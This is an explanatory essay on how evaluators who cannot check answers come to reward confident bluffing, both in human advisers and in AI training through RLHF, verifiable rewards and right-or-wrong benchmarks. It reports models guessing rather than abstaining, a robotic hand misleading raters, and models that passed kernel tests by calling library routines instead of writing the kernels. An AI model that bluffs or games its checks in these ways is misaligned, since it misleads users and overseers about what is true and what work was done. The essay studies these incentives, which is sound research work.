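# How judges who cannot check the answer reward confident bluffing, in people and in AI models

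## What separates an evaluator from the truth

People often have to judge advice or work when they cannot check whether it is correct. They then rely on signs of quality, such as how sure the source sounds. The same situation arises when developers train AI language models, because the training is based partly on the judgments of people who read two answers and say which they prefer.

Suppose a company wants to know whether merging its two regional sales offices would raise its profits, and it interviews two consultants. One is certain that it would. The other puts the chance at about 60%, says that the sales data are thin, and names two things that could spoil the plan. The company hires the first consultant and merges the offices, and its profits rise a little the following year. But a competitor also closes that year, and interest rates fall. Nobody can know what profits would have been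 without the merger, so nobody will learn which consultant understood the question better.

Economists call a service a credence good when buyers often cannot verify its quality even after using it. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, count doctors, lawyers, car mechanics and financial advisers among the sellers. Armbrüster (2009), in *Fostering reputation and growth?*, starts from the same uncertainty about quality to explain how consultants market themselves. The way consultants are paid does little to reduce this uncertainty, because many professional advisers earn money when people buy or follow their advice, whether or not it is accurate, as Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) point out in *Cheap talk and credibility*.

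### Ground truth and evaluator distance

Ground truth is the fact or outcome that settles whether an answer or a piece of work is right. For the two consultants, it is the difference between the profits the company made and the profits it would have made with two offices. That difference exists even though no one can observe it. Some questions, such as which of two birthday poems is more charming, have no ground truth, and a confident answer to one of them does much less harm.

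Evaluator distance is how hard it is for an evaluator to learn the truth. It has four parts: missing expertise, missing information, the effort of checking, and delay.

An evaluator who lacks expertise cannot interpret evidence even when it is in front of them. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer give the example of a mechanic who replaces a car's broken cooler when a new gasket would have been enough. The car now works, so the driver cannot tell that the larger repair was unnecessary. A person rating AI-written code has the same problem when the program runs but contains a security hole that only a specialist would spot. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) classes this as a fundamental limit of training on human ratings, because people can judge hard tasks badly even with full information and plenty of time.

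Even an expert evaluator can lack the information needed to judge an answer. If only one executive attended a negotiation, the board of directors has nothing to compare that executive's account with. Casper and colleagues describe a similar case in AI from 2020, in which raters gave feedback on a robotic hand that had to grasp an object in three-dimensional space, but they saw it in flat images. The hand ended up moving between the raters and the object instead of towards the object, because the raters could not tell the difference.

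Evaluators could often find out the truth if they took the time. An investor, for example, could spend weeks comparing ten years of an adviser's recommendations with what the markets did. Raters of AI answers face a smaller version of this choice on every item. They can see at a glance that a model has refused a request, but they have to stop and search to check a factual claim. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, note that raters look for shortcuts and so tend to rely on surface features such as fluency. Raters are also commonly paid per example, according to Casper and colleagues, which gives them another reason to hurry.

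Delay can also separate an evaluator from the truth. Most public health experts surveyed in October 2005 gave bird flu about a 10% chance of beginning to spread efficiently between people within three years. Anyone who wanted to reward the best forecaster had to wait until late 2008. An evaluator may rate a language model's twenty-year maintenance plan for a bridge within minutes, long before anyone can see how well the plan works.

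These obstacles often occur together, but they have different solutions. Money can buy expertise and pay for checking, and disclosure can supply information. Neither makes an outcome arrive sooner, so an evaluator facing delay must either wait or reward something else in the meantime. The difficulty of judging correctly also depends on the evaluator, since a specialist can spot the security hole much more easily than anyone else can.

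### Bluffing, lying and honest error

Bluffing is presenting an answer or result with more confidence than one's evidence supports, whether or not one intends to deceive. If the first consultant had only the same thin sales data as the second, their certainty was a bluff, even if the merger did raise profits.

Under the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a liar makes a statement they believe is false, intending the other person to believe it. The consultant would be lying if he expected the merger to lose money. He would have made an honest error if his evidence pointed firmly towards a profit, he reported it with matching confidence, and the merger then failed. Strong confidence would be justified if he had watched forty similar mergers and nearly all of them had paid off, but the client would hear the same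 sentence in all of these cases.

In *On bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt (1988) distinguished bluffing from lying by the speaker's relation to the truth. A bluff, he wrote, is "more especially a matter not of falsity but of fakery". A liar must think he knows the truth, because he is steering people away from it, but a bluffer needs no view of the truth and may turn out to be right. Frankfurt still counted bluffing as a kind of deception. The broader definition doesn't require deception, because it is very hard to establish what a language model intends, while anyone who has the ground truth can compare how sure its answers sound with how often they are correct. Frankfurt argued that bluffing becomes unavoidable whenever circumstances require someone to speak beyond what they know, and this applies to people and models alike.

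A bluff can convey confidence through precision alone, without a word like "certainly". In an example from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a student or model that is unsure of a date answers "September 30" when only "sometime in autumn" is justified.

### Calibration

To tell bluffing from justified confidence, an evaluator needs a series of answers and must know which are correct. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy. When a well-calibrated adviser makes claims with 70% confidence, about 70% of them are right. Suppose three advisers answer the same ten questions, and each gets six right.

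| Adviser | Stated confidence | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 90% on all ten | 6 of 10 |
| Boris | 60% on all ten | 6 of 10 |
| Chloe | 80% on five, 40% on five | 4 of the first five, 2 of the others |

All three are equally accurate. Anna is overconfident by 30 percentage points. Boris is perfectly calibrated, but his confidence doesn't help a client pick out his good answers. Chloe is calibrated at both confidence levels, and her confidence also separates her better answers from her worse ones, so a client who acts only on those she gives 80% will be right four times in five. In *Communicating Uncertainty* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2012), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff lists this ability to discriminate, called resolution, as a separate part of good forecasting.

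An adviser whose 90% claims come true 90% of the time would still score six or fewer out of ten in about one round in eighty, so Anna's result is strong evidence against her but not proof. A single question provides much weaker evidence. As Fischhoff observes, one event cannot refute any probability except 0% or 100%. A failed merger could therefore have refuted the consultant who claimed certainty, but no outcome could have refuted the one who said 60%. So claiming certainty is fairly safe unless the client will find out the truth.

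Fischhoff notes that when American weather forecasters give a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time, whereas the foreign policy experts Philip Tetlock followed for many years were generally overconfident. Weather forecasters soon learn whether it rained. This fits the idea that distance from the truth matters, though weather and foreign policy differ in many other ways.

### How the truth can drop out of a model's training

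Developers first train a language model to predict text, and then usually to imitate examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) generally comes next, and trains the model to produce outputs that human raters prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the three steps of RLHF in statistical terms.

A rater, a person paid to compare or score model outputs, reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Liu and colleagues give an example from a public dataset in which someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One answer is just "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions change, and suggests checking a current source. The rater preferred the second, which was correct as well as more cautious. But the record shows only the preference, and it would look the same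 if the rater had known nothing about South Africa and had chosen on style. The correct answer affects the data only as far as raters know it or look it up.

**A reward model learns their choices.** The reward model is a second model, trained to predict raters' preferences and used to score outputs in training. In the standard version, if two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that a rater prefers the first is

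P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of one point raises that to about 73%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the raters' recorded choices most probable. Only differences between scores matter, so no point on the scale means "false". When both answers are wrong, the rater still picks one, and that answer gets the higher score. The South African pair alone doesn't show whether the rater was rewarding the right name, the greater length or the polite caveat. Over thousands of pairs, the reward model will learn whatever predicts the choices, and Casper and colleagues stress that it learns from human approval, not the ground truth.

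**The model trains against the reward model.** The language model now generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. No person has to look at these answers. Liu and colleagues distinguish an answer's true quality from its learned score, and show that a reward model that is accurate on average can still mislead, because a search for the highest scores tends to settle on answers that the reward model overrates. Some of those answers will be unlike anything the raters saw. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, which limits the drift but adds no information about what is true. Repeating all three steps with fresh comparisons brings the raters back, but they are no closer to the truth than before.

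Training can still improve accuracy when raters can easily check an answer and do so, because the reward model is then trained on choices that reflect which answers are correct.

### Tasks that a program can check

For some work, developers can replace the reward model with a checker, a method called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on this kind of training, describes the reward as a computation, such as checking whether the answer matches or the tests pass. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions with a database to consult, and games as suitable work. A program that compares two numbers gives no credit for an assured tone. The reward is often 1 or 0, and Liu and colleagues explain that the developer no longer has to interpret noisy opinions. The main difficulty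 is instead that the model may rarely hit on a right answer to learn from.

Much of what people want from a model has no such checker. Liu and colleagues see the two methods as complements, because a test of correctness does not measure helpfulness or tone. The checks that do exist can also be wrong. *TritonRL* (2025) reports that models told to write custom kernels, small programs that run directly on graphics chips, produced code that called ready-made routines from a standard library instead. The code passed its tests even though the models had not written the kernels.

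Checkable rewards also leave one reason to bluff. Kalai and colleagues argue that if a right answer earns a point and "I don't know" earns nothing, a model does best by guessing.

### A claim that evidence can test

The central claim is that as answers become harder for an evaluator to check, rewards depend less on accuracy and more on confidence. The reward can be a consultant's fee, an employee's promotion or a model's training score.

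Half of the claim is close to true by definition, because an evaluator with no access to the ground truth can respond to accuracy only through something visible. It is less clear how fast the influence of accuracy falls as checking gets harder, and whether confidence replaces it. Evaluators might instead go by reputation, the quality of the argument, or a preference for caution. Fischhoff writes that experts fear decision-makers will reward "bravado or waffling over candor", so the fear covers evasive answers as well as confident ones.

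A fair test varies confidence and accuracy separately, both when the evaluator can check the answer and when the evaluator cannot. The claim fails if confident wrong answers lose as much reward when the evaluator cannot check as when the evaluator can, or if added confidence earns no more when the evaluator cannot check. Finding only that confident advisers are more persuasive would be weak evidence, because they may also be better informed. Sah and colleagues criticize earlier research on naturally confident advisers for this reason, arguing that the people who followed them may have been behaving rationally.

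The confidence heuristic means taking a source's confidence as a sign of its accuracy, and it can serve people well. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of two friends choosing between two restaurants. Ava has heard from her sister that one is much better, and Ben knows nothing about either. Ava speaks with more confidence, so Ben defers to her, and both eat well without Ava having to explain how she knows. This works because the friends want the same thing and because people usually sound about as sure as they are. A used-car dealer who promises that a car is good for five more years may also know more than the customer, but the customer has less reason to trust the dealer's confidence because the dealer wants a sale.

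Even without a conflict of interest, confidence can be only loosely linked to accuracy. Sah and colleagues report that the two often go together in people, but sometimes only weakly and sometimes not at all. AI models show a similar pattern. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that their hedged answers were wrong more often than their unhedged ones, but that most of the wrong answers carried no hedge. The company with two sales offices therefore had some reason to listen to the consultant who was certain, but no way to find out how good that reason was.

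## Why guessing can pay better than admitting ignorance

The consultant who claimed certainty about the merger ran little risk, because the client could never learn whether the claim was right. But most clients check some of the advice they buy. Whether an adviser gains by bluffing them depends on how often they check and how much the adviser loses by being wrong.

### How often a client has to check

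Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A consultant has to explain why a shop's sales have fallen, and her best explanation has a 30% chance of being right. If she presents it as certain and the client never checks, she earns 1. If the client checks, she earns 1 when she is right and loses L when she is wrong. If she hedges, she earns h whatever happens. Write c for the chance that the client checks and p for the chance that she is right. Bluffing pays when

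(1 − c) + c[p − (1 − p)L] > h.

The left side simplifies to 1 − c(1 − p)(1 + L). In other words, she keeps the full reward unless the client checks and she turns out to be wrong, in which case she forgoes the 1 and pays L as well. Rearranging gives the check rate below which bluffing pays:

c < (1 − h) / [(1 − p)(1 + L)].

Suppose a guess has a 30% chance of being right (p = 0.3), admitting ignorance earns 0.5 (h = 0.5), and the penalty for a mistake the client catches is 1 (L = 1). If a right or unchecked answer earns 1, bluffing earns more on average than admitting ignorance as long as the client checks less than about 36% of the time. Raising the penalty to 4 lowers that threshold to about 14%, so the client needs to check only slightly more than one answer in seven to make bluffing the worse choice.

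A confident consultant's expected reward rises with p at the rate c(1 + L), so halving the check rate halves the gain in expected reward from being more accurate. With L = 1 and checks on half of all answers, a consultant who is right 5% of the time expects 0.05 and one who is right 95% of the time expects 0.95. If the client checks only one answer in fifty, the two consultants expect 0.96 and 0.998.

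### Good experts, bad experts and unanswerable questions

The calculation takes the penalty for a mistake as given. But much of that penalty is damage to the adviser's reputation, which depends on what a sensible client infers about the adviser from the mistake. Backus and Little (2020) model this problem mathematically in *I Don't Know*. Their working paper of the same name, Backus and Little (2018), opens with a story about the basketball executive Daryl Morey. Interviewers at the consulting firm McKinsey told him he was not certain enough in his opinions. He said that was because he wasn't certain, and they replied that clients were paying $500,000 a year.

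In the model, the head of an environmental agency asks an expert whether a chemical is harmful so that she can decide how strictly to regulate it. A good expert can read the scientific literature, and a bad one can't. The question is answerable if the literature settles whether the chemical is harmful, and unanswerable otherwise.

A good expert learns whether the chemical is harmful if the question is answerable, and learns that nobody knows if it isn't. A bad expert learns neither, and can't tell whether the literature has no answer or he has failed to understand it. The agency head can't see how able the expert is or how hard the question is. She hears "harmful", "harmless" or "I don't know", sets the policy, and perhaps learns more later before forming an opinion of the expert, who wants her to think he is good.

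Suppose the expert is as likely to be good as bad, the question is as likely to be answerable as not, and the chemical is as likely to be harmful as harmless. Out of 40 such experts, 10 are good and know the answer, 10 are good but face an unanswerable question, and 20 are bad. If all of them are honest, 30 say "I don't know", and 10 of those 30 are good. So admitting ignorance lowers the agency head's estimate that an expert is good from 1/2 to 1/3, even when the expert is good and correctly reports that there is no answer.

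If the judge never learns anything more, she can't tell an expert who falsely claims to know from the 10 who do. As long as she expects honesty, an expert can raise his reputation to 1 by falsely claiming to know, so experts won't stay honest.

### Checking whether the answer was right

The obvious remedy is what Backus and Little call state validation, which means checking afterwards whether the expert's answer was correct. Take an expert who doesn't know and guesses "harmful" while the agency head expects honesty. Half the time the guess is right, and she takes him for one of the 10 who knew. The other half of the time it is wrong, and she concludes that he didn't know. But he would have told her the same thing by saying "I don't know", so her estimate is again 1/3. On average the guess earns him

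1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3,

which is twice what he gets for admitting ignorance.

The agency head will eventually realize that experts are guessing, but this doesn't restore honesty. When all 30 uninformed experts guess, 15 of them are right, so 25 of the 40 experts give correct answers. Of those 25, 15 are good, so a correct answer is now worth only 3/5. A wrong answer is still worth 1/3. Guessing therefore earns an average of 7/15, or about 0.47, which is still better than silence. State validation doesn't get anyone to admit ignorance, but it still helps her, because correct answers are now some evidence of ability and the experts who know the answer pass it on.

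### Checking whether the question had an answer

Difficulty validation means checking afterwards whether the question could have been answered at all. Other experts can do this in peer review by judging whether the evidence could support any conclusion. Sometimes the outcome also provides evidence. For example, a very close election suggests that nobody could have known the winner in advance.

This changes the incentives of a good expert facing an unanswerable question. If he says "I don't know", the agency head later learns that nobody could have known. Every honest expert would have said the same, so her estimate of the chance that he is good stays at 1/2. If he claims an answer, she later learns that the question was unanswerable. A good expert would not have claimed to know, so her estimate drops to 0. She can conclude this without finding out whether the chemical is harmful.

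A bad expert has a harder choice because he doesn't know whether the question is answerable. If he admits ignorance, he gets 1/2 when it is unanswerable and 0 when it is answerable, since a good expert would have found the answer. That averages 1/4. If he guesses, he gets 0 when it is unanswerable and 1 when it is answerable, because the agency head checks only whether an answer existed. That averages 1/2, so he is tempted to guess.

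Backus and Little show that, if experts care about the policy itself but only very slightly, full honesty is possible only when

share of answerable questions ≤ g / (1 + g),

where g is the share of good experts. With g = 1/2, the limit is one third. Above it, bad experts guess some of the time, and once two thirds of questions are answerable they always guess. At one half they guess half the time. They stop there because each extra guesser makes a claim of knowledge less impressive. With 10 of the 20 bad experts guessing, a claim on an answerable question comes from a good expert two times in three, and so does an admission of ignorance on an unanswerable one. Either choice then earns a bad expert 1/3 on average. A good expert who admits ignorance ends up at 2/3, higher than before he spoke.

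The expert's slight concern for policy is necessary. Without it, an expert who knows that the chemical is harmful has no reason to say so rather than call it harmless, because the agency head checks only whether the question had an answer. Backus and Little (2020) prove in *Supplemental Information for “I Don’t Know”* that the agency head then learns nothing about the chemical. If she checks both the answer and the difficulty, full honesty just becomes possible at one half, because guessing helps a bad expert only if the question was answerable and he guessed right.

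The table shows what an expert who doesn't know the answer can expect when the agency head believes that everyone is honest. The last column gives the weight he must put on good policy, relative to his reputation, before honesty becomes his best choice. His guess leads her to regulate too strictly or not at all when moderate rules would be safer. On the model's scale, where the best policy is worth 1 and the worst 0, this lowers the policy's value by 1/4 on average. The weight is the reputation he gains by guessing, divided by this loss.

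| What she later learns | Good expert: admit / guess | Bad expert: admit / guess | Weight needed for full honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/3 / 1 | 1/3 / 1 | 8/3 |
| Whether the answer was right | 1/3 / 2/3 | 1/3 / 2/3 | 4/3 |
| Whether the question had an answer | 1/2 / 0 | 1/4 / 1/2 | 1 |
| Both | 1/2 / 0 | 1/4 / 1/4 | 0 |

Under difficulty validation, easier questions can lead to worse decisions. If the share of answerable questions rises from one third to one half, good experts know the answer more often, but bad experts start to guess, so the agency head has to discount what every expert tells her. The average value of her policy falls slightly, from about 0.79 to 0.78.

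### How much a wrong answer can prove

State validation fails only if a wrong answer looks no worse than silence. Many readers will find that odd, because a confident mistake is usually more embarrassing than admitting ignorance. Backus and Little get this result from a restriction, which they call Markov sequential equilibrium, on what the agency head can credibly believe.

The restriction requires experts who face the same expected rewards to behave in the same way, and the agency head to interpret even surprising events on that basis. A good expert with an unanswerable question knows no more about the chemical than a bad expert does, so their guesses are equally likely to be right, and if one would guess, so would the other. A wrong answer therefore shows that the expert didn't know, but not whether he is good or bad. The agency head could threaten to treat every mistake as proof of incompetence,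 but after a mistake she would have no good reason to believe that it was.

The usual definition of equilibrium in such games allows her that belief, because nobody gives a wrong answer in an honest world and the definition leaves open what she should conclude from one. If a mistake lowers her estimate to 0, a guess in the example earns 1/2 on average, which still beats the 1/3 for silence, so state validation fails here even without the restriction. State validation can succeed where good experts are common. If 80% of experts are good and half of all questions are answerable, two thirds of those who admit ignorance are good. Silence is then worth 2/3 and a guess 1/2, so honesty holds. With the restriction, the same guess is worth 5/6 and honesty fails again. The condition for honesty under difficulty validation is the same with or without the restriction.

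Without the restriction, some experts could admit ignorance even if nobody checked anything. Good experts would be honest, bad experts would guess half the time, and every message would leave the agency head's estimate at 1/2. But the experts would have no reason to prefer honesty, and Backus and Little point out that a tiny random disincentive to lie would break this arrangement.

The restriction is most convincing when good and bad experts are equally poor guessers. An experienced toxicologist with no conclusive studies to rely on may still guess better than an impostor, so a mistake would be some evidence of incompetence. Backus and Little accept that such small differences could allow other outcomes, but reply that anyone who relies on them should say what the difference is. Their result is best read as a warning that checking answers may not be enough, rather than as proof that it never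 works.

### Exams that reward a guess

Nearly all benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare language models, give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A wrong answer therefore scores the same as "I don't know", just as a wrong guess earned the expert the same reputation as silence.

The core of the argument Kalai and colleagues made in 2025 is that guessing always scores better on average than abstaining when a right answer gets one point and anything else gets none. If the model's best guess has probability p of being right, answering has an expected score of p, which is above zero because some possible answer always has a chance of being right. A model that picks a random date for a stranger's birthday has about one chance in 365 of getting a point, while admitting ignorance gets it none. Web search doesn't change this, because the model still gains by guessing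 whenever the search fails.

The grader in this case has the correct answers and checks every response, but guessing is still rewarded because wrong answers lose no points. Being able to check answers removes the reward for bluffing only if the evaluator also treats a wrong answer as worse than no answer.

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. Abstaining still scores 0. The expected score for answering is

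p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Multiplying by 1 − t, which is positive, gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t, so answering has a positive expected score only when p is above t. With t = 0.75, the deduction is 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints it as 2). A model that is 80% sure then expects to gain 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points from answering, and one that is 60% sure expects to lose 0.6. The consultant's formula gives the same rule if the client checks every answer and a hedge earns nothing. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, traces the idea of answering only above a threshold set by the penalty for errors to work by Chow in 1970. Some human exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have also deducted points for wrong answers. The proposal's new step is to state the penalty in the question itself, in mainstream benchmarks, so that the test-taker can adjust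 to it.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the argument, compares two OpenAI models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy alone, but a penalty of just a tenth of a point per error would put GPT-5-mini ahead. When the prompt told both models always to answer, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%. So the usual score had ranked o4-mini above a model that could answer slightly more questions correctly and tended to decline when it was likely to be wrong.

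Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple way to reduce errors on four newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5: each model answered every question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. This cut errors on all four models but also lowered their accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini. A developer judged on accuracy would have dropped the method. But when the prompt stated the scoring rule, the method improved all four models' scores at every penalty level tested.

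### Objections to the grading argument

The mathematics shows what a test-taker should do under a scoring rule, but it doesn't prove that benchmarks cause models to bluff. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose data and training methods partly by headline scores, and nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed graded answers only as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" might still score below an answer with factual errors. But benchmark scores are evidently not the only pressure on developers, because in Kalai and colleagues' own example, OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it declined most SimpleQA questions and lost accuracy by doing so.

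The same papers trace many of a model's errors to pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong at the end of pretraining. Right-or-wrong grading could explain why those errors persist through later training, but it can't explain where they come from.

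Another objection is that stating a penalty may not change what models do. Moon tested twelve versions of four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters each. Raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% should have made them abstain more often, but it lowered their abstention rate by less than one percentage point. By contrast, adding a line that allowed only an answer or the words "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%.

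Larger models have given mixed results. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), eleven leading models of the time almost never abstained, even when told of penalties ranging from 1 to 100. The four models in the 2026 SimpleQA experiment did abstain more as the penalty rose, but all four would have scored higher at penalties of 3 and 9 by never answering. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that a prompt written for GPT-4o barely worked on Google's Gemma 3 27B, which abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. At the highest threshold, most paraphrases of the prompt worked much better.

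These results weaken the case for stated penalties as a quick fix for existing models. They don't refute the argument about incentives, which concerns what developers select and train for over time. Models trained mostly without such penalties may never have learned to respond to them. Training models on confidence scores tests the incentive argument more directly.

Even a model that follows the rule needs to know its own chance of being right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent scoring rule and cautions that it gives the model an incentive but not this knowledge. But lack of self-knowledge can't be the whole problem, because models still barely responded to the threshold even when Moon gave them a candidate answer and the probability that it was correct.

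Graders make mistakes as well. Many benchmarks use another language model as the judge, and Kalai and colleagues note that such judges sometimes accept long wrong answers, even in mathematics. Suppose a judge has a false positive rate of f, meaning that it accepts that share of wrong answers as right. Answering then pays whenever

p > (t − f) / (1 − f).

A penalty for wrong answers discourages guessing only to the extent that the judge can detect them. If the penalty is set so that a model should answer only when it is more than 75% confident, but the judge accepts a fifth of wrong answers, the model gains by answering at anything above about 69% confidence. If the judge accepts more than 75% of wrong answers, guessing always raises the model's expected score, however unlikely the guess is to be right.

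Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that their three categories of right, wrong and no answer don't distinguish serious errors from minor ones and leave out partial hedges such as "I would guess". They add that real users rarely tell a model how confident it should be before answering.

### What the calculations leave out

In Backus and Little's model, an expert either claims an answer or admits ignorance. He can't give a probability such as 60%, so the agency head can't reward calibration. The model also assumes that he knows whether he is competent. A bad expert who mistakenly believed he had understood the literature would give the same confident answers even with no incentive to bluff, and changing his rewards would do little to stop him.

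Repeated dealings could help honest experts more than they do in the model. Suppose the agency head checks twenty answers from each expert, and half the questions are answerable. A good expert who speaks only when he knows will average ten right answers and no wrong ones. A bad expert has about one chance in a thousand of guessing right ten times in a row, so a long record without mistakes is very hard to fake. Backus and Little argue that their restriction still applies in a repeated game if the agency head's current opinion of the expert captures everything relevant about the expert's past. An evaluator who remembers the whole record, and distinguishes mistakes from admissions of ignorance, could do better. But the evaluator would need many checked answers, which are scarce when outcomes take years to arrive.

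The model also leaves out the effort of gathering information. Backus and Little suggest that an expert would find it easier to admit ignorance if a client who probably won't hire him again paid him a flat fee. But they add that rewarding correct answers may encourage experts to gather information, and a flat fee loses that benefit. Their compromise is to give experts different incentives and questions. A client might pay some for being right and ask others only whether the evidence is solid.

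Finally, evaluators may value candour for its own sake. If the client raises the reward for a hedged answer from 0.5 to 0.8, the consultant gains by bluffing only when the client checks less than 14% of the time, down from 36%. Raising the penalty for a mistake from 1 to 4 had the same effect. The client can raise the reward without checking more often, but if it is too generous, consultants who know the answer would hedge too. The agency head sometimes has good reason to be generous to experts who admit ignorance. When she can find out whether questions had answers, and at least two thirds of them did, only good experts in the model ever say "I don't know". Real evaluators may not reason this way, and experiments on advisers have tested how evaluators respond to confidence and doubt.

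## How people judge advisers and colleagues whose accuracy is hidden

Psychologists have offered two accounts of how listeners treat an adviser who sounds surer than the evidence allows. According to the first, listeners use the confidence heuristic, treating confidence as a sign of accuracy, even when the adviser's results should have made them doubt. According to the second, the calibration hypothesis, listeners believe a confident adviser only until they can compare the confidence with the results, and an adviser who overclaimed then loses credibility. The difference matters to a client deciding how much advice to check, because checking will do little to discourage bluffing unless listeners use the results.

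### Two advisers and 24 stocks

Price and Stone (2004) named the confidence heuristic in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*. In each of three experiments, college students compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. The moderate adviser was reasonably well calibrated. The extreme adviser favoured the same direction on every stock but with 15 percentage points more confidence, saying 80% where the moderate adviser said 65%. The students also learned whether each stock rose, and both advisers had predicted the direction correctly for 18 of 24 stocks.

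In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the extreme adviser. They also thought that adviser knew more. Stone said in Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001) that people even credit a more confident adviser with more correct judgments than the adviser made.

The preference is understandable. Suppose the moderate adviser always says 75% and the extreme adviser always says 90%, and each is right on 18 of 24 stocks. On those 18, the extreme adviser's forecast misses the outcome by 10 points and the moderate adviser's by 25. On the other six, the misses are 90 points and 75. The extreme adviser is closer on three stocks out of four and has a smaller average miss, 30 points compared with 37.5. A student who goes through the results stock by stock will therefore conclude that the extreme adviser is better. To see the overconfidence,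 the student would have to count the correct calls over the whole series and compare the resulting 75% with the claimed 90%.

So the students had the outcomes but still had some way to go before they knew how far to trust each adviser.

### Witnesses who make mistakes

The main evidence for the calibration hypothesis came from two sets of experiments that Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues published in 2007 and 2008. As Sah and colleagues describe them, participants read hypothetical eyewitness testimony about whether a suspect was at the scene of a crime, then learned that a witness had made an error. The error badly damaged the witness's credibility if the witness had been confident, but did much less harm if the witness had sounded unsure.

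Tenney and colleagues explained this by what they called a presumption of calibration. People initially assume that speakers are about as accurate as they sound, which gives confident speakers an advantage. Once people have evidence, they judge by that instead. Tenney and colleagues use calibration to mean "being confident when right and unconfident when wrong", which is looser than a match between percentages and results.

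Both accounts predict that people will favor the more confident person when nobody can check who is right. They disagree only about what happens after the results are known, and the experiments behind them differed in too many ways to settle which is correct. For example, the people judging witnesses were told of a clear mistake, whereas the students judging stockpickers had to work out the problem from a long series of percentages.

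### Guessing strangers' weights

Sah and colleagues suspected that both results were sound and differed because of how easily people could compare confidence with accuracy. They tested this using a task with a clear right answer, guessing people's weights from photographs.

Each participant saw a head-and-shoulders picture of a stranger who weighed between 90 and 230 pounds, then divided 100% probability among fourteen ten-pound weight bands. A fictional adviser then named one band and gave a confidence level, for example 65% that the person weighed 90 to 99 pounds. The researchers told participants that the adviser had seen a full-body picture and so had better information. Participants could then revise their estimates. Accurate estimates earned lottery tickets for $100 prizes.

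In the first experiment, 184 participants were each randomly assigned one of four advisers. Two advisers expressed high confidence, averaging 95%, and two expressed low confidence, averaging 30%. Within each pair, one adviser was right about the first five photographs and the other was wrong about all five, by two to four bands. Participants learned the true weight after each of these photographs. They then judged five more with the adviser's help, without hearing the adviser's confidence or learning the true weights, and rated the adviser on six qualities such as competence and reliability. The credibility score is the average of these six ratings.

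These advisers were far easier to judge than the stockpickers. The chance of being wrong five times in a row is about three in ten million for an adviser who is right 95% of the time, but about one in six for an adviser who claims 30% confidence and is right that often. Participants therefore had little reason to complain that the unconfident adviser who was always wrong had misled them. By contrast, a stockpicker who is right 90% of the time would still have about a one in 36 chance of getting 18 or fewer out of 24 right.

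The second experiment repeated the task with 377 new participants and five photographs. After each photograph, 120 of the participants learned how far off the adviser had been. Their ratings closely resembled those from the first experiment.

| Adviser | First experiment | Second experiment, free feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 4.00 | 4.41 |
| Unconfident and right | 3.67 | 4.27 |
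| Unconfident and wrong | 2.84 | 2.98 |
| Confident and wrong | 2.23 | 2.39 |

Confident advisers who were wrong got the lowest ratings in both experiments. Accuracy affected ratings much more than confidence did, and participants were lenient towards an adviser who was right but had sounded unsure. In the second experiment, the gap between 4.41 and 4.27 could easily be due to chance.

These averages give a rough estimate of when sounding sure improves an adviser's ratings. In the second experiment, it raised the rating by 0.14 points when the adviser turned out to be right and lowered it by 0.59 points when the adviser turned out to be wrong. Sounding sure would therefore raise the expected rating only if the chance of being right were above about 81%. In the first experiment, the threshold is about 65%. People in these experiments judged confident mistakes more harshly than hesitant ones,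 whereas the agency head in Backus and Little's model thought no worse of a wrong answer than of silence. But the hesitant adviser still named a band every time, so the experiments don't show how people would have rated an adviser who said "I don't know".

Sah and colleagues also measured persuasion, meaning how far participants moved towards the advice. Someone who first estimates 150 pounds, hears 170 and settles on 165 has moved three quarters of the way, a score of 0.75. In the first experiment, accurate advisers scored 0.84 and inaccurate ones 0.54, and confidence made no clear difference.

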